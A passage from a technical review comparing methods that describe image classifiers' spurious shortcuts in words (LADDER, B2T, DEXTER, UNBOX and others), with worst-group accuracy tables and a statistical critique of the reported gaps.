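LADDER keeps the features fixed and retrains only the last layer, which turns features into an answer, rather than retraining the whole network with group DRO. Ghosh and colleagues call the last layer the head and train one for each hypothesis.

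The program converts each similarity $s_H(x)$ into a probability and gives the image a pseudo-attribute of 1 if the probability exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With the usual logistic conversion, this cut-off corresponds to a similarity of zero. CLIP similarities between pictures and sentences are usually positive, so using the raw values would give almost every image a pseudo-attribute of 1. The program presumably rescales the similarities before converting them.

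Ghosh and colleagues describe two ways to train the heads. One uses the training images and weights each by $1/P(y \mid \text{attribute})$, so an image counts for more when its class is rare among images with that attribute. The other uses the pseudo-attributes to draw a balanced set from held-out validation images, then fine-tunes the head on that set. Balancing worked better, and their main results use it.

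For a new image, the program computes the similarity to every hypothesis and uses only the head that belongs to the best match:

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H} s_H(x), \qquad \hat y = g_{H^{*}}\big(\Phi(x)\big).$$

Ghosh and colleagues call this an ensemble, but it selects one head rather than averaging the heads' answers. In the discovery stage, the images that need help are those that lack an attribute, such as X-rays without a tube. Yet the rule selects the head whose attribute seems most present, so an X-ray without a tube will often go to the head for some other hypothesis. LADDER's scores therefore reflect the whole set of hypotheses and how the program chooses among them, so it is hard to credit a good score to any one description.

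The source of the images also matters. LADDER trains its head on the validation images, which in Waterbirds are evenly divided between land and water backgrounds, unlike the training images. They therefore contain almost no correlation between bird and background for the head to learn, even if the pseudo-attributes are poor. B2T trains its networks only on the skewed training images. Running LADDER with arbitrary attributes on the same validation images would show how much of its gain comes from the written descriptions.

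### Scores on photographs and medical images

Ghosh and colleagues compare LADDER with 15 training methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the closest in design. Like LADDER, it retrains the last layer on balanced validation images, but it uses true group labels to balance them. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent. The networks are ResNet-50s for the first three datasets and the larger EfficientNet-B5 for the mammograms.

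| Data | Group that determines the score | Ordinary training | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | The worst of the four groups | 69.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | The worst of the four groups | 62.2 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Pneumothorax without a chest tube | 60.3 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RSNA mammograms | Cancer without calcifications | 69.8 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| VinDr mammograms | Abnormal without calcifications | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

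LADDER beats DFR by 3.2 points on Waterbirds and by 1.8 points on CelebA, where the gap amounts to about three photographs in the smallest test group. It is surprising that inferred attributes do better than true labels on the same kind of repair, and LADDER's use of several heads may explain part of the difference. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, LADDER scores 84.5% on Waterbirds and DFR scores 76.2%. In the DEXTER paper, Carnemolla and colleagues report slightly higher scores for LADDER than the table above, with 92.4% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

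The medical gains look larger but are harder to interpret. Each medical score is computed only on patients who have the disease, so it measures how many of them the classifier catches. A head that predicts disease more readily will catch more of them and raise more false alarms among healthy people. Rebalancing can easily have this effect, since only 486 of the 11,913 patients in the RSNA data have cancer.

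Ghosh and colleagues report overall performance on these datasets as the area under the ROC curve, which falls only slightly, from 87.4% to 86.8% on the chest X-rays and from 86.9% to 86.2% on VinDr. Because this measure covers all possible thresholds, it does not change when a classifier simply becomes more likely to answer "disease". The gain of almost 37 points on VinDr over ordinary training could therefore come partly from a shift in threshold. The accuracy on healthy patients at the same threshold would show whether it does.

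The RSNA result is also based on few cases. The researchers keep 10% of the data for testing, which would contain about 49 patients with cancer, and even fewer who had cancer but no calcifications. They report a spread of 0.0 for LADDER's medical scores, which doesn't help in judging how much the scores might change with another run or sample.

LADDER's advantage over methods that address one bias should be clearest when a dataset has several. UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two cues that can mislead a classifier, the background and an object beside the car. Ghosh and colleagues compare LADDER with Whac-A-Mole, a method that needs to know the types of shortcut in advance. The last three rows show how many points accuracy drops when one or both cues are misleading.

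| Measure | Ordinary training | Whac-A-Mole | LADDER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean accuracy (%) | 96.4 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Drop with a misleading background | 15.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Drop with a misleading object | 11.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Drop with both misleading | 69.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

LADDER has the smallest drops in accuracy, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is more accurate than Whac-A-Mole. But if each drop is relative to the mean accuracy in the table, LADDER gets 88.4% of the hardest images right and Whac-A-Mole gets 89.4%. Whac-A-Mole is also more accurate when only one cue is misleading. LADDER's accuracy varies less because it is lower on the easy images. LADDER's result is still strong for a method that receives no information about the shortcuts.

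### Opposite descriptions of the same classes

Both papers apply their methods to three ImageNet classes and find a similar attribute in each, but they differ on whether that attribute helps or harms. The first two columns of numbers come from Kim and colleagues and the last two from Ghosh and colleagues.

| Class | Attribute | B2T: accuracy with it | B2T: whole class | LADDER: with it | LADDER: without it |
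|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | Flower (LADDER: yellow flower) | 20.9 | 30.0 | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| Horizontal bar | Playground | 9.5 | 70.8 | 82.7 | 61.4 |
| Stethoscope | Baby (LADDER: children) | 24.4 | 69.1 | 93.6 | 58.2 |

B2T reports that the classifier fails on horizontal bars in playgrounds, mistaking them for swings, while LADDER reports that it does well in playgrounds. Both could be right, because the classifiers may differ. B2T examined CLIP itself, used as a classifier without further training, and the two papers report very different accuracies for the ant class. LADDER's list for horizontal bars also appears to contain a mistake, since three of its five attributes (green leaves, yellow flowers and a black ant) are also in its list for ants, with almost the same accuracies.

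An engineer would still need to know which description is true of a given classifier, since one would require more pictures of playgrounds and the other more pictures taken elsewhere. The retraining test would not help much, because both descriptions divide the images the same way.

### Dependence on captions and reports

B2T can only find what appears in the captions. Kim and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays and satellite images, using ClipCap as the captioning model. ClipCap captioned one chest X-ray "broken nose", and its captions for aerial views were correct but trivial, such as "city from the air". Kim and colleagues conclude that such fields need a specialised captioning model.

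LADDER relies less on captions of individual images, because it only needs a collection of relevant sentences. For chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues used radiologists' reports from another hospital dataset and a version of CLIP trained on X-rays. They also tried replacing the reports with descriptions of the correctly classified X-rays generated by two specialised models, RaDialog and CheXagent, but these worked less well than the real reports. The same substitution with LLaVA made little difference on ordinary photographs.

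Better captions may help on photographs too. When GPT-4o replaced the default captioning model, BLIP, LADDER's worst-group accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. With ClipCap, the figures were 91.8% and 87.4%. These differences are small for test groups of this size. The text of the paper's appendix also gives higher figures for GPT-4o, 94.5% and 91.9%, than the table it discusses.

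The mammogram sentences came from templates. In earlier work, a team that included a radiologist had filled in the templates with about ten kinds of finding, such as masses, skin thickening and calcifications. The shortcut in both mammogram datasets is calcification, so the right answer was in LADDER's short list of candidates before the search began. LADDER picked out calcifications, but this is an easier task than finding an unknown bias.

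Some failures involve factors that captions and reports don't mention. Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the scanner settings and patient details of correctly classified cancer cases from the RSNA data. Its output listed age as a possible factor, and accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. The template sentences don't mention age, so LADDER could not have found this gap from them.

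## Descriptions found without seeing the data, with and without access to the weights

Unlike B2T and LADDER, DEXTER and UNBOX find descriptive words without any photographs. A program writes a short prompt, an image generator draws a picture from it, and the classifier scores the picture for one of its classes. The program then revises the prompt to raise the score, often hundreds of times. The words that lead to high scores become the description of that class. DEXTER uses gradients to choose each change, so it needs the classifier's weights. UNBOX, which a team overlapping with DEXTER's released in March 2026, needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

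### How DEXTER searches for a word

DEXTER starts with an unfinished sentence, "a picture of a", followed by a blank. BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, fills the blank. On its own, BERT would choose a word that is common in such sentences, so DEXTER puts an adjustable vector of 768 numbers, called a soft prompt, in front of the sentence. The search changes only this vector, while BERT, the image generator and the classifier stay fixed.

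To find one word for Waterbirds or CelebA, Carnemolla and colleagues repeat these steps 1,000 times.

1. BERT reads the soft prompt and the sentence, and gives a score to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary.
2. The program adds random noise to the scores and picks the entry with the highest total.
3. A fixed table converts this entry to CLIP's vocabulary, because the generator reads its prompts through CLIP's text encoder. An entry with no counterpart becomes a vector of zeros, which makes a useless prompt, so the search learns to avoid it.
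4. Stable Diffusion, the image generator, draws the completed sentence.
5. The classifier gives the picture a probability $n$ of belonging to the target class.
6. The program computes how the soft prompt should change to raise $n$, by following the gradient back through the classifier, the generator and BERT.

Picking a single word would normally block the gradient, because a tiny change in BERT's scores usually leaves the choice of word unchanged. The program gets round this with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. If $l_j$ is BERT's score for word $j$ and $g_j$ is the noise, the generator receives the word with the largest $l_j + g_j$. The gradient, in the usual implementation, comes from a smooth version of the choice:

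$$\tilde{o}_j = \frac{e^{(l_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(l_k + g_k)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1 .$$

The generator therefore always draws a real word, while the soft prompt can still move gradually towards better words. The noise also makes the program try a range of words instead of repeating the one BERT gives the highest probability.

### The second loss

The loss for a class is $-\log n$, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. In preliminary experiments, Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient of this loss was very small by the time it reached the soft prompt, and the search slowed down or failed to converge.

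They added a second loss that bypasses the classifier and the generator. The program records the word $y$ that has given the best results so far, and the new term rewards BERT for giving that word a high probability $s_y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log n \; - \; \log s_y .$$

A sentence with several blanks has one such term for each blank. A new word replaces the recorded one only if its average loss, over every time it has come up, is lower than the recorded loss. Averaging prevents a word from being chosen just because it happened to have a low loss on one picture.

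This protection starts only at a word's second appearance. Suppose "lake" has appeared three times with an average loss of 0.16, and "office" appears once with a loss of 0.05. "Office" becomes the recorded word and stays there until another word averages below 0.05, and meanwhile the second loss pushes BERT towards "office". The searches that Carnemolla and colleagues traced still got past poor early choices. For the ImageNet class "patio", the recorded word changed from "head" to "tree", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and then "patio".

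The researchers ran DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes to measure the effect of the second loss. For half of these classes, the classifier's five most important internal features all respond to something incidental, and for the other half they all respond to the object itself. The researchers generated 100 pictures from the words found for each class and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class. The table gives the average percentages.

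| Sentence | First loss only | Both losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| One blank | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| Six blanks | 11.8 | 75.4 |

The second loss makes a large difference, although results vary between classes with standard deviations of 23 to 39 points. The class name alone scores 64.7% overall. DEXTER's six words score well above it on the classes with incidental features (63.0% against 43.1%) but only slightly above it on the others (87.9% against 86.4%), as expected if the extra words name cues other than the object. However, the words for Waterbirds and CelebA came from sentences with one blank, and such sentences did worse than the class name on the ImageNet classes.

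### The words DEXTER found

Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search four times per class, excluding words found in earlier runs. They later sorted the training images using the resulting words, such as "sea" for waterbirds, "woods" for landbirds and "woman" for blond hair.

None of the words found for Waterbirds names a bird. A prompt such as "a picture of a sea" would normally produce a seascape, so the search suggests that the background alone can push the classifier towards "waterbird". But the classifier never trained on pictures without birds, and it must assign every picture to one of its two classes. Its prediction for an empty seascape is therefore weak evidence of how it would classify a clearly visible albatross in a forest.

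The CelebA words are harder to interpret. "Woman" may raise the score for blond hair because the classifier associates women with blondness, or because Stable Diffusion generates more blond women than blond men. In the second case, the classifier is correctly responding to hair. Generating men and women with the same hair colour would help separate these explanations. "Person" and "head" fit nearly every picture in CelebA.

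Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether misleading starting words affect the result. They started the search for "tiger" with "lion", for example, and made similar substitutions for the other ImageNet classes. The average score was 76.8% with misleading words and 75.4% with normal ones. They take this as evidence that the results reflect the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion. The test shows that the starting word matters little, but it cannot rule out an effect of Stable Diffusion's biases, because the same generator produced the images in both conditions.

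### Written reports from generated pictures

DEXTER can also produce sentences. It generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to a class, GPT-4o mini captions them, and a second instance of the same model turns the captions into a report that must include a verdict on whether the class is biased. The retraining test uses only DEXTER's words, so its score does not measure the quality of these reports.

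The reports cover classifiers that tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One classifier was trained on data in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older ones. The published reports on that classifier describe both classes as biased and mention gender, but also mention skin tone, facial features and expressions. The report on the younger class refers only to a "slight focus" on men. A reader who did not know about the planted gender bias would have trouble telling it apart from the other suggestions. The reports on a classifier trained on balanced data find no significant bias.

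In a separate check on the 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues took phrases from each report and added them to the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For "hockey puck", it rose from 0% to 79% after the researchers added ice hockey play and player confrontations to the prompt.

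They conclude that the reports describe cues the classifier uses, but some of the gain may come from the generator instead. Stable Diffusion may draw an unrecognisable puck when the prompt gives no context, and a recognisable one when the prompt mentions a game. In that case, even a classifier that looked only at the puck would improve.

### How UNBOX searches with probabilities alone

Without gradients, a program can tell that a prompt scored 0.3 but not which change would raise the score. UNBOX leaves that decision to a language model. At step $t$, a generator $G$ draws the prompt $p_t$, and the classifier $\phi$ returns the probability of the target class $j$:

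$$x_t = G(p_t), \qquad s_t = \phi(x_t)_j .$$

The program derives two signals from these scores. The trend compares the new score with a running average of the earlier ones:

$$\bar{s}_{t-1} = \alpha\, s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}_{t-2}, \qquad T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1} .$$

The trend counts as "up" if $T_t$ is above 0.0001, "down" if it is below −0.0001, and "flat" otherwise. The intensity measures how far the score falls short of a threshold:

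$$I_t = \max\{0,\; \tau_{\text{high}} - s_t\} .$$

A large shortfall calls for a "strong" change to the prompt, a smaller one for a "moderate" change, and a very small one for a "micro" change.

If the running average was 0.20 before a score of 0.40, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the average becomes 0.30. If the next score is 0.35, it is lower than the previous score but still above the average, so the trend is "up". With a threshold of 0.9, the intensity is 0.55, so the prompt still needs substantial changes.

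A lookup table turns the two signals into a short instruction, such as to continue in the same direction with small adjustments. One language-model agent reads this instruction and the current prompt, then writes a critique. A second agent applies the critique and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words. If the score is very low, getting worse or unchanged for three steps, the first agent should try a different scene, subject or action. Carnemolla and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for both agents, and FLUX.1-schnell to generate the pictures.

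UNBOX reports that the two signals alone gave unstable results, because the agents could discard a good idea and later return to a bad one. The method therefore keeps two kinds of memory. One holds the last ten prompts and critiques, and the other holds every prompt that scored above a second threshold, together with its best individual words. To find those words, the program splits each good prompt into words, drops words such as "the" and "and", generates a picture from each remaining word alone, and scores it. It keeps the five highest-scoring words and shows them to the first agent in later steps.

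Scoring words separately matters because a high-scoring prompt can contain words that contribute nothing. It also keeps several cues for one class. For example, the classifier may associate "dog sled" with huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing, and a single prompt could easily include just one of these.

### From a bird prompt to "branch" and "water"

For ordinary class descriptions, UNBOX starts from "a picture of a random object" and has to work out what the class is. For slice discovery, Carnemolla and colleagues hint at the domain by starting it from "a picture of a bird" for Waterbirds and "a picture of a celebrity" for CelebA. They argue that an auditor would normally know this much about a classifier. The hint also narrows the search, because the second agent is instructed to keep the subject of the prompt unless the critique names another. If a bird stays in the picture,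 the main things left to vary are the kind of bird and its surroundings.

They also raise both thresholds from 0.01 to 0.9. A probability of 0.01 is well above average for one of ImageNet's thousand classes, but with only two classes, almost any bird picture would pass that threshold for both.

The words for slice discovery come from the pictures, not from the prompts. LLaVA supplies five detailed descriptors of each picture that scores high for the target class, and the program ranks the descriptors by their frequency over the whole search. Carnemolla and colleagues added this step because a search for the best overall prompt can average out details that matter only for some images. On Waterbirds, the step gave "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

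Unlike B2T's CLIP score, ranking by frequency does not filter out words that fit every image. Image generators often draw birds on branches, so "branch" may be common in the pictures for both classes. UNBOX could correct for this by subtracting a descriptor's frequency in pictures of the other class.

### Associations and failures

The three methods give nearly opposite words for the same class of bird.

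| Class | B2T, from mistakes | DEXTER, from gradients | UNBOX, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | forest, woods, tree, branch | seas, sea, lake, harbor | water |
| Landbird | ocean, beach, water, lake | fence, woods, jungle, backyard | branch |

B2T's words describe the failing images directly, but DEXTER and UNBOX report associations from which a reader has to infer the failures. For example, if the classifier associates water with waterbirds and branches with landbirds, it will probably do badly on waterbirds among branches and landbirds on water.

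This requires judging which associations are incidental. "Webbed feet" would be a good cue for a waterbird, and crossing it with landbirds would not produce a useful slice. It also requires assuming that a classifier that relies on a cue will be less accurate on the crossed groups. A classifier may rely on water when it has no better cue and still recognise a duck in a forest. Neither search measures the error rate on the crossed groups, so someone would have to collect such pictures and measure it.

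On CelebA, DEXTER produced the words "woman, person, head, girl", none of which refers specifically to the blond men on whom the classifier fails. A person has to infer "man" as the opposite of "woman", whereas B2T found "man" directly.

Some failures don't come from an association that a search could find. One example is the failure on wardrobes in dark rooms, which B2T helped to find. A search for pictures that a classifier confidently recognises as wardrobes would probably return typical wardrobes, and nothing in their descriptions would suggest that darkness causes errors.

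If every available photograph of a waterbird shows it on water, a classifier that relies on the background may make almost no mistakes, so B2T will have almost nothing to caption. DEXTER and UNBOX, which search for associations, can still find this one because the generator can draw scenes that the photographs lack.

### What "data-free" covers

The DEXTER paper's results table lists the method as using no data, and the UNBOX paper's table lists UNBOX as using no weights, data or true group labels. These entries describe only the search for words. The worst-group accuracies in the same rows, roughly 89% to 91%, come from classifiers retrained on the labelled training images. As with B2T, the retraining may also have used true group labels on the validation images, because DEXTER follows the same training scheme.

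The retraining test requires training images, which limits how well it can measure UNBOX's usefulness in its intended setting. A customer of a commercial classifier usually has neither the weights nor the training set, so they could not carry out this repair, but they could still use the descriptions to decide which images to collect and test.

### Costs and limits

DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class, and its developers ran their experiments on three H100 data-centre graphics processors. Generating 100 pictures and a report adds about 15 seconds. At that rate, processing all thousand ImageNet classes would take about a week.

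UNBOX takes about 15 seconds per step on two H100s and runs for up to 1,000 steps per class, so a full-length search takes a little over four hours, and a thousand of them would take nearly six months. Many searches should be shorter, because UNBOX stops once the classifier has assigned ten pictures in a row to the target class. That rule suits a classifier with a thousand classes. If it also applies to Waterbirds, a search for "landbird" could end after its first ten pictures because the generator's default bird happens to look like a landbird to the classifier.

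UNBOX also needs fairly detailed outputs. At the start of a search on ImageNet, the target class may have a probability below 0.001, and the trend depends on differences of 0.0001. A service that returned only its top answer, or rounded probabilities to whole percentages, would give the search very little information at that stage.

Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX does poorly when a classifier depends on texture, fine colour patterns or simple shapes. Their example is the class "howler monkey", for which many ImageNet pictures show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Changes to the prompt hardly affect the score, so the search has only a weak or noisy trend to follow and does not converge. DEXTER also searches through words and probably has a similar weakness. When no word fits, a method that uses real photographs can still show them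 to a person.

### CLIP-Dissect and WWW

Other methods name the neurons inside a network. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to measure how well each word in a long list fits each image in a collection, and records how strongly each neuron responds to the same images. It then gives each neuron the word whose pattern of fit across the images best matches the neuron's responses. Oikarinen and Weng tried four matching rules. The best one raises a word's score for fitting the images that activate the neuron and lowers it for fitting images in general. The method named all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

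The images need no annotations and can come from any source, but the choice affects how accurate the descriptions are. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct description is the class name. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar in meaning the chosen word was to the class name. The average similarity was 0.53 with ImageNet validation images and 0.37 with images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

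Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, start from the images that activate a neuron most. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are CLIP's vectors for these images, $t_j$ is its vector for word $j$, and $t_0$ is its vector for an empty phrase such as "a photo of", the score of the word is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\cos(v_i, t_j) - \cos(v_i, t_0)\big].$$

WWW keeps every word that scores above a fixed fraction of the highest score. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity lowers every word's score by the same amount, so it changes how many words pass but not their order. Suppose two words have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, the empty phrase has 0.20, and the fraction is 0.9. Without the subtraction, the cut-off is 0.27 and both words pass. With it, the scores are 0.10 and 0.08, the cut-off is 0.09, and only the first word passes. WWW also estimates how much each neuron contributed to a prediction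 and marks the part of the image responsible, which requires gradients.

Ahn and colleagues tested WWW and CLIP-Dissect on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, using a list of about 80,000 nouns. WWW's words included the exact class name for 64.5% of the neurons, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. WWW can return several words per neuron, which makes an exact match easier. The two methods were closer on F1 score, which also penalizes wrong extra words, with 0.42 for WWW and 0.36 for CLIP-Dissect.

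The UNBOX paper compares all four methods on the 30 ImageNet classes. Each method supplies five words per class, and a text model measures how close they are to the class names. The scores, which the paper calls similarities, look like the fraction of classes whose correct name was closest to the five words, because random words score 0.03, or about 1/30, and every score for CLIP-Dissect and WWW is a rounded multiple of 1/30.

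| Method | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP-Dissect | Internal activations and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Internal activations and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |

On this reading, UNBOX's lead over WWW on the ResNet-50 is about one class, while UNBOX's score varied by almost three classes between runs. Its lead over DEXTER is larger, but UNBOX also uses a newer image generator and a far larger language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having the weights. In a test on ten classes, UNBOX scored 0.90 with its memory of good prompts and 0.50 without it, so the memory seems to matter a great deal. These classes must have been easier than average, since the full method scored 0.64 on all 30.

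The collapse of CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer does not match the results of Ahn and colleagues, who found that it named output neurons about as well on the vision transformer as on the ResNet-50. The results probably differ because, for CLIP-Dissect and WWW, the UNBOX team took only one of the five words from the output neuron and the other four from the layer before it.

Naming a class is also a different task from describing a failure. "Waterbird" would be a perfect answer in this comparison, but it doesn't describe a failure. Carnemolla and colleagues note that a low score may mean the classifier relies on the wrong cue. If its "space bar" output responds to any picture of typing, "typing" describes that output more accurately, even though it is further from the class name.

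The UNBOX paper leaves CLIP-Dissect and WWW out of its retraining results. Either method could supply words for the test, for example from the neurons that contribute most to "waterbird", without changing the rest of the procedure. CLIP-Dissect would find them in minutes, so including it would be a quick way to check whether the much slower searches produce better words.

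## Comparison with true group labels and with methods that use no words

A worst-group accuracy of about 90% is hard to judge without results from other methods. The natural comparisons are group DRO trained on true group labels and methods that infer groups without describing them in words. Carnemolla and colleagues list results for ten methods in the UNBOX paper. Of these, LfF, GEORGE, JTT and CNC use no words, while LADDER, B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX do. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with the spread between runs where the paper gives one.

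| Method | Weights | Data | True groups | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | yes | yes | no | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 97.3 | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 94.9 |
| LfF | yes | yes | no | 78.0 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| GEORGE | yes | yes | no | 76.2 ± 2.0 | 95.7 | 54.9 ± 1.9 | 94.6 |
| JTT | yes | yes | no | 83.8 ± 1.2 | 89.3 | 81.5 ± 1.7 | 88.1 |
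| CNC | yes | yes | no | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 90.9 | 88.8 ± 0.9 | 89.9 |
| Group DRO, oracle groups | yes | yes | yes | 89.9 ± 1.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 ± 1.5 | 93.3 |
| LADDER | no | yes | no | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 93.1 | 89.2 ± 0.4 | 89.8 |
| B2T | no | yes | no | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 ± 0.9 | 93.2 |
| DEXTER | yes | no | no | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 ± 0.01 | 91.7 |
| UNBOX | no | no | no | 88.6 ± 0.2 | 91.0 | 90.01 ± 0.3 | 90.91 |

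For the methods that use words, the access columns cover only the search for the words. LADDER is marked "no" under weights, although it needs internal features.

The methods that use words score about as well as group DRO with true group labels. CNC, which uses no words, is 0.1 points behind UNBOX on Waterbirds and 0.4 points behind LADDER on CelebA.

Several teams trained the networks behind the ten rows, each with its own search over settings. Kim and colleagues took the earlier values in their B2T table from the CNC paper, *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), and the same values recur in the DEXTER and UNBOX papers. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues had copied the LfF and GEORGE values from earlier papers. The group DRO row comes from another source, since the March 2022 version of the CNC paper gives 88.9% for the worst group on CelebA, not 90.0%.

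### How the wordless methods infer groups

All four wordless methods rely on ordinary training picking up the spurious correlation. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them will respond differently to a waterbird in a forest than to one on a lake, and the difference shows which images break the correlation.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one. *Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) explains that LfF treats the images that the biased network learns poorly as the minority. It then gives those images more weight when training the main network. An image can also be hard to learn because the bird is half hidden or the label is wrong, and LfF has no obvious way to tell such images from minority ones.

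Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and records which training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on data in which each of those images appears many times. Suppose the first network misclassifies 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 60 other images, and JTT includes each of these 100 images 50 times. Waterbirds on land then make up about 21% of the training data instead of 1.2%. The first network needs early stopping or strong regularisation, because a network that has memorised every label makes no mistakes to repeat.

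GEORGE clusters the internal features of an ordinarily trained network and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Of the methods that use no words, it is the closest to B2T, which also runs group DRO on inferred groups. B2T scores 14.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 35.5 points higher on CelebA. A likely reason is that clusters of faces can form around pose or lighting as easily as around gender, whereas the word "man" specifies which difference CLIP should use. But different teams ran the two methods, so some of the gap may come from their settings.

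Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses an ordinary network's answers to choose pairs of images for a second network to compare.

1. They train an ordinary network with regularisation and record its answer for every training image. On Waterbirds this answer mostly reflects the background. Grouping the images by clusters of the network's features worked better than using the answers directly.
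2. They draw an image at random, for example a waterbird that the network calls a waterbird.
3. They draw several positives, which have the same class but a different answer, such as waterbirds that the network calls landbirds.
4. They draw several negatives, which have a different class but the same answer, such as landbirds that the network calls waterbirds.
5. They adjust the second network so that the image's feature vector moves towards the positives and away from the negatives.

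If $z$ is the feature vector of the first image, scaled to length one, and $z^+_m$ and $z^-_k$ are those of the positives and negatives, the contrastive loss for one positive is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z \cdot z^+_j/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{z \cdot z^-_k/\tau}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take one positive with a similarity of 0.2, one negative with a similarity of 0.8, and $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is 6.0. If training swaps the two similarities, it falls to 0.002. The second network also learns to classify the images, and its total loss is a weighted sum of the two.

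Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, it was 62.3% on Waterbirds, no better than ordinary training, and 61.5% on CelebA.

They also prove a bound on how far the loss of a class's worst group can exceed the class's average loss. One part of the bound shrinks as the features of the class's groups move closer together, which is what CNC tries to achieve. The other part shrinks only as the smallest group grows. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land, this second part alone is 73% of the largest possible loss at 95% confidence. So the theorem supports the idea behind CNC but guarantees very little on Waterbirds.

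### Sampling error and the gaps between methods

The smallest CelebA test group contains 180 photographs of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group accuracies of 88.9%, 47.8% and 41.1% match 160, 86 and 74 of these classified correctly. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy of 91.4% matches 587 correct out of 642 waterbirds on land.

If a network's true accuracy on a group is $A$, its measured accuracy on $n$ test images has a standard error of

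$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points on CelebA and 1.2 on Waterbirds. The difference between two methods has a larger standard error because both scores are uncertain. The next table applies the formula to some of the gaps, assuming the scores come from these two groups and the methods make independent errors.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap in points | Gap in test images | Standard error of the gap |
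|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B2T over ordinary training | CelebA | 42.7 | 77 | 4.3 |
| GEORGE over ordinary training | CelebA | 7.2 | 13 | 5.3 |
| CNC over JTT | CelebA | 7.3 | 13 | 3.7 |
| B2T over CNC | CelebA | 1.6 | 3 | 3.2 |
| B2T over oracle group DRO | CelebA | 0.4 | 1 | 3.1 |
| B2T over ordinary training | Waterbirds | 28.1 | 180 | 2.2 |
| CNC over JTT | Waterbirds | 4.7 | 30 | 1.9 |
| LADDER over UNBOX | Waterbirds | 3.8 | 24 | 1.6 |
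| B2T over oracle group DRO | Waterbirds | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |

The gains over ordinary training are far too large to be sampling error, except for GEORGE's on CelebA. B2T's lead over oracle group DRO is well within sampling error on both benchmarks.

These standard errors are probably too large, because all the methods are tested on the same images and are likely to fail on many of the same ones. Only the images on which two networks disagree show which network is better. A conventional significance test at the 5% level requires at least six such images, even if the same network is right on all of them. Six images equal 3.3 points on CelebA and 0.9 points on Waterbirds. B2T's lead over oracle group DRO is too small to pass even this more favourable test on either benchmark when one network from each method is compared. LADDER's lead over UNBOX on Waterbirds might well pass, although LADDER also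 had the advantage of retraining on balanced validation images.

The spread between training runs does not include this sampling error. UNBOX's spread of 0.2 points on Waterbirds means repeated runs gave nearly the same score on the same 642 pictures. The score could easily change by a point or more on 642 new pictures of the same kind.

Carnemolla and colleagues report an even smaller spread for DEXTER on CelebA, 0.01 points around a score of 91.3%. Accuracy on the 180 photographs of blond men changes in steps of 0.56 points, so if one of three runs differed from the other two by one photograph, the spread would be about 0.26 points. If all three runs had the same accuracy, the closest possible scores would be 91.1% and 91.7%. The 0.01 may be a fraction, meaning one percentage point. Otherwise, the worst group in DEXTER's runs was probably one of the much larger groups rather than the blond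 men.

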